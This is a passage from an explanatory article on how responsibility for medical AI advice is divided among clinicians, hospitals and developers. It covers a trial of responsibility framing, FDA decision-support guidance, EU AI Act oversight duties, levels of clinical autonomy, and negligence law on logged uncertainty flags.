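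One reason to keep the clinician in charge is their access to the patient, an advantage that Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024) and their co-authors include in a diagram of the usual arrangement. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make a separate argument in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that patients with several conditions often fall outside the populations in trials and guidelines. Departing from the technically correct answer can then be good medicine, and "someone must answer for that deviation". Parsons and Rodman expect a clinician who will see the patient again, and answer for the result, to weigh the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

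These arguments are compatible because one concerns who can catch the software's errors and the other who should choose the treatment. Parsons and Rodman add that clinicians truly own a decision only if they still reason about it. A physician who clicks through 20 flags a week would not meet that condition. According to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla and Ezekiel Emanuel argue instead that keeping humans in the loop may make care worse.

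Dividing the duties would take both arguments into account. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price proposes that regulators and hospitals give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, with training and continuing monitoring. In the long run, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as a tool that can work without constant oversight. Under a limited role, the physician of a flagged patient might be responsible for the decision about antibiotics, given the facts he could obtain. The hospital would be responsible for the trigger's threshold, the errors the trigger misses and the time staff have to respond.

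### A trial of three ways to divide responsibility

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether telling physicians that they are responsible makes them more careful. They ran the study online with 105 licensed hospital physicians in China and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each of four groups.

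The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. They could revise their diagnosis if it differed from the AI's. Before starting, each group read a different statement about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers, and prompts during the cases reinforced it. One group had full responsibility, and another shared it equally with the developers. In the "dynamic" group, the reminders appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had no such intervention.

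| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

The dynamic group got about one more case in ten right than the control group (95% confidence interval for the difference 4.3 to 20.7 percentage points). Full responsibility made no detectable difference, although the interval (−8.9 to 9.8 points) is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. The equal group's lower accuracy was not statistically significant, but its confidence matched its accuracy much less closely. If the gaps between confidence and accuracy represent overconfidence, as seems most likely, physicians in the equal group were on average about 88% confident but right half the time.

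Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with GPT-5.2 and revised their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups. The equal and dynamic groups did not differ significantly on either measure, and initial accuracy was similar in all four groups, so the dynamic group seems to have made better revisions, not just more of them. The equal group's result is harder to explain, because GPT-5.2 probably answers most licensing questions correctly, and physicians who followed it more should then have improved. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made these physicians less vigilant, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

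The trial was small, the physicians knew which arrangement they had, and no real patients or lawsuits were involved. It also tested a prompt triggered by disagreement with the AI's advice rather than by the model's uncertainty. Such a prompt would not appear after a handover, when the physician sees no advice to disagree with, or if the physician and the AI both attributed the 78-year-old's breathlessness to heart failure. The trial gives some support for prompting clinicians at the moment of decision, but none for the idea that a general statement of responsibility improves decisions. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could weaken the prompts over time.

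### The FDA's guidance on independent review

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding. It explains which software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the FDA's device rules. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, sets out four criteria that such software must meet:

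1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

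The fourth criterion is the most relevant to unreliable advice. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the data behind the algorithm and the results of its validation, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. For each patient, it recommends showing what is known and unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

The FDA's recommendations favour a flag that gives its reason, which an entropy score alone does not. A physician who sees "no drug list available" can ask the patient or her pharmacy, while "low confidence" gives him no starting point. For a dialysis patient, a notice that her creatinine lies far above the values in the training data would explain why a confident sepsis prediction might be wrong. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most relevant details first.

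The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours therefore remains a device, and by the same reasoning so would a sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment. The pneumonia model for the 78-year-old fails the first criterion because it analyses her X-ray. Adding a flag would not exempt the sepsis alert or the pneumonia model. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the boundary remains vague because the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

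Under the guidance, automation bias also includes omission, meaning a failure to act because no prompt appeared. This is another reason for caution about silently withholding doubtful advice.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that state each system's accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people. If a model is known to do worse in patients on dialysis, the developer would disclose that in the instructions. Article 13 does not expressly require a confidence score for each patient.

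Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case, and stop the system. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends structured override protocols and says that overseers need the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate a system. Under an override protocol, Hart's refusal would have been a recognised step instead of an argument with a senior colleague.

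These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, set new start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that medical devices fall into the second group if an outside body must assess their conformity. Most AI devices need this assessment, including most decision support software that counts as a device. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may be exempt from the high-risk rules.

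The duties could still change before August 2028. A separate proposal from the European Commission would make the medical device rules the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies to devices.

### Five levels of clinical autonomy

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when software acts as well as advises. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy, which apply to a particular task and action, not to a whole product. The examples here are hypothetical:

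| Level | Example for the 78-year-old |
|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Displays her weight and kidney results |
| A1: advisory decision support | Suggests a higher dose of diuretic |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order, which her physician must approve |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Changes the dose itself within fixed limits |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages her fluid balance and adapts its approach over time |

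Responsibility changes most between A2 and A3, where the software no longer needs a clinician's approval for each action. Liu and Liu propose that hospitals record what each system may do and under which conditions, and link that permission to evidence from the place where the system operates. If the conditions are not met, controls would withhold, downgrade or suspend the action.

An entropy trigger could serve as one of those controls. If the software had been adjusting the woman's diuretic at A3 and its output became too uncertain, it could drop to A2 and request a physician's approval for the next dose. That is safer than continuing without approval, but it returns the decision when it is hardest, to a physician who may not have followed the earlier changes. The request would need to include the recent doses and results and the new order. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their examples do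 not establish that delegated action is safe, and they regard higher levels as optional.

### A logged flag as evidence

Under English negligence law, a doctor's decision must be reasonable but need not be right. *Bolam* (1957) established that doctors are not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must withstand logical scrutiny. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies these tests to AI and argues that better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow the software. Such a duty could arise only if the tool is lawful and suited to the patient, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the tool made the recommendation.

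Confidence matters within this framework. Berz would expect a reasonable doctor at least to engage with a high-confidence recommendation from a validated system. Low confidence could instead trigger escalation to human review, and relying on the software becomes harder to justify in complex cases for which nobody trained it. A logged flag could therefore help or harm the clinician, depending on what followed:

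| What happened | Likely effect of the log |
|---|---|
| The clinician followed flagged advice without checking, and it was wrong | Harms, because it shows a specific warning |
| The clinician rechecked, recorded reasons and followed the advice, and it was wrong | Helps, because it shows a considered response |
| The clinician rejected flagged advice for recorded reasons, and it was right | Helps, because the software itself was in doubt |
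| The clinician followed unflagged advice, and it was wrong | Helps, unless other findings clearly contradicted the advice |

These are inferences from Berz's argument, since none of the cases it relies on involved an AI flag. The table also omits the handover, where the clinician had no advice to follow or reject. In that case, the record of the clinician's own reasoning would matter most.

Missing records can matter as much as existing ones. In *Keefe*, an employer had failed to take required noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, a medical case, the court refused to draw the requested inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz concludes that courts may draw inferences against a party that should have preserved an AI system's outputs and did not, particularly if the duty to keep records was meant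 to protect the missing information. Such an inference would not formally reverse the burden of proof.

The AI Act will strengthen such arguments in the EU, because Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That duty has the same postponed start date. Six months is also short, since a negligence claim may begin years after the treatment. Clinicians also have an interest in longer storage. If the hospital keeps only a record that a flag appeared, the physician cannot later show that the message was vague or arrived after the decision.

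A flag may also create a duty towards the patient. Under the *Montgomery* judgment, doctors in the UK must tell patients about material risks. Berz argues that these may include a known higher risk of AI misdiagnosis in the patient's group. A complexity flag based on measured errors would document such a risk. A flag that reflected only a general lack of testing in that group might not be enough, because Berz ties the duty to a clinically significant risk for the particular patient.

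The number of flags makes the clinician's legal position worse. The ward doctor in the earlier example received 20 flags a week, five of which marked real errors. If she checked five at random, the log would contain 15 unanswered warnings, three or four of them about wrong advice. If a patient came to harm, a lawyer would point to one ignored warning without showing the 15 needless flags she had received that week.

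Hospitals and developers may also gain legally from flagging too much. In the earlier threshold table, going from 200 flags to 400 halved missed errors but put 180 more flags on correct advice. If an institution expects blame for unflagged errors but bears little of the burden of needless flags, it has a reason to choose the lower threshold, even where the higher one would be better for patients.

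A fairer log would therefore cover the system as well as the clinician. It would store the exact message, the score and threshold, any missing data, the model version, the test results the clinician opened and the reasons the clinician gave. It would also record how many other flags the clinician received that day and how often such flags had proved right, so that a court could judge the clinician's response in light of the conditions at the time.
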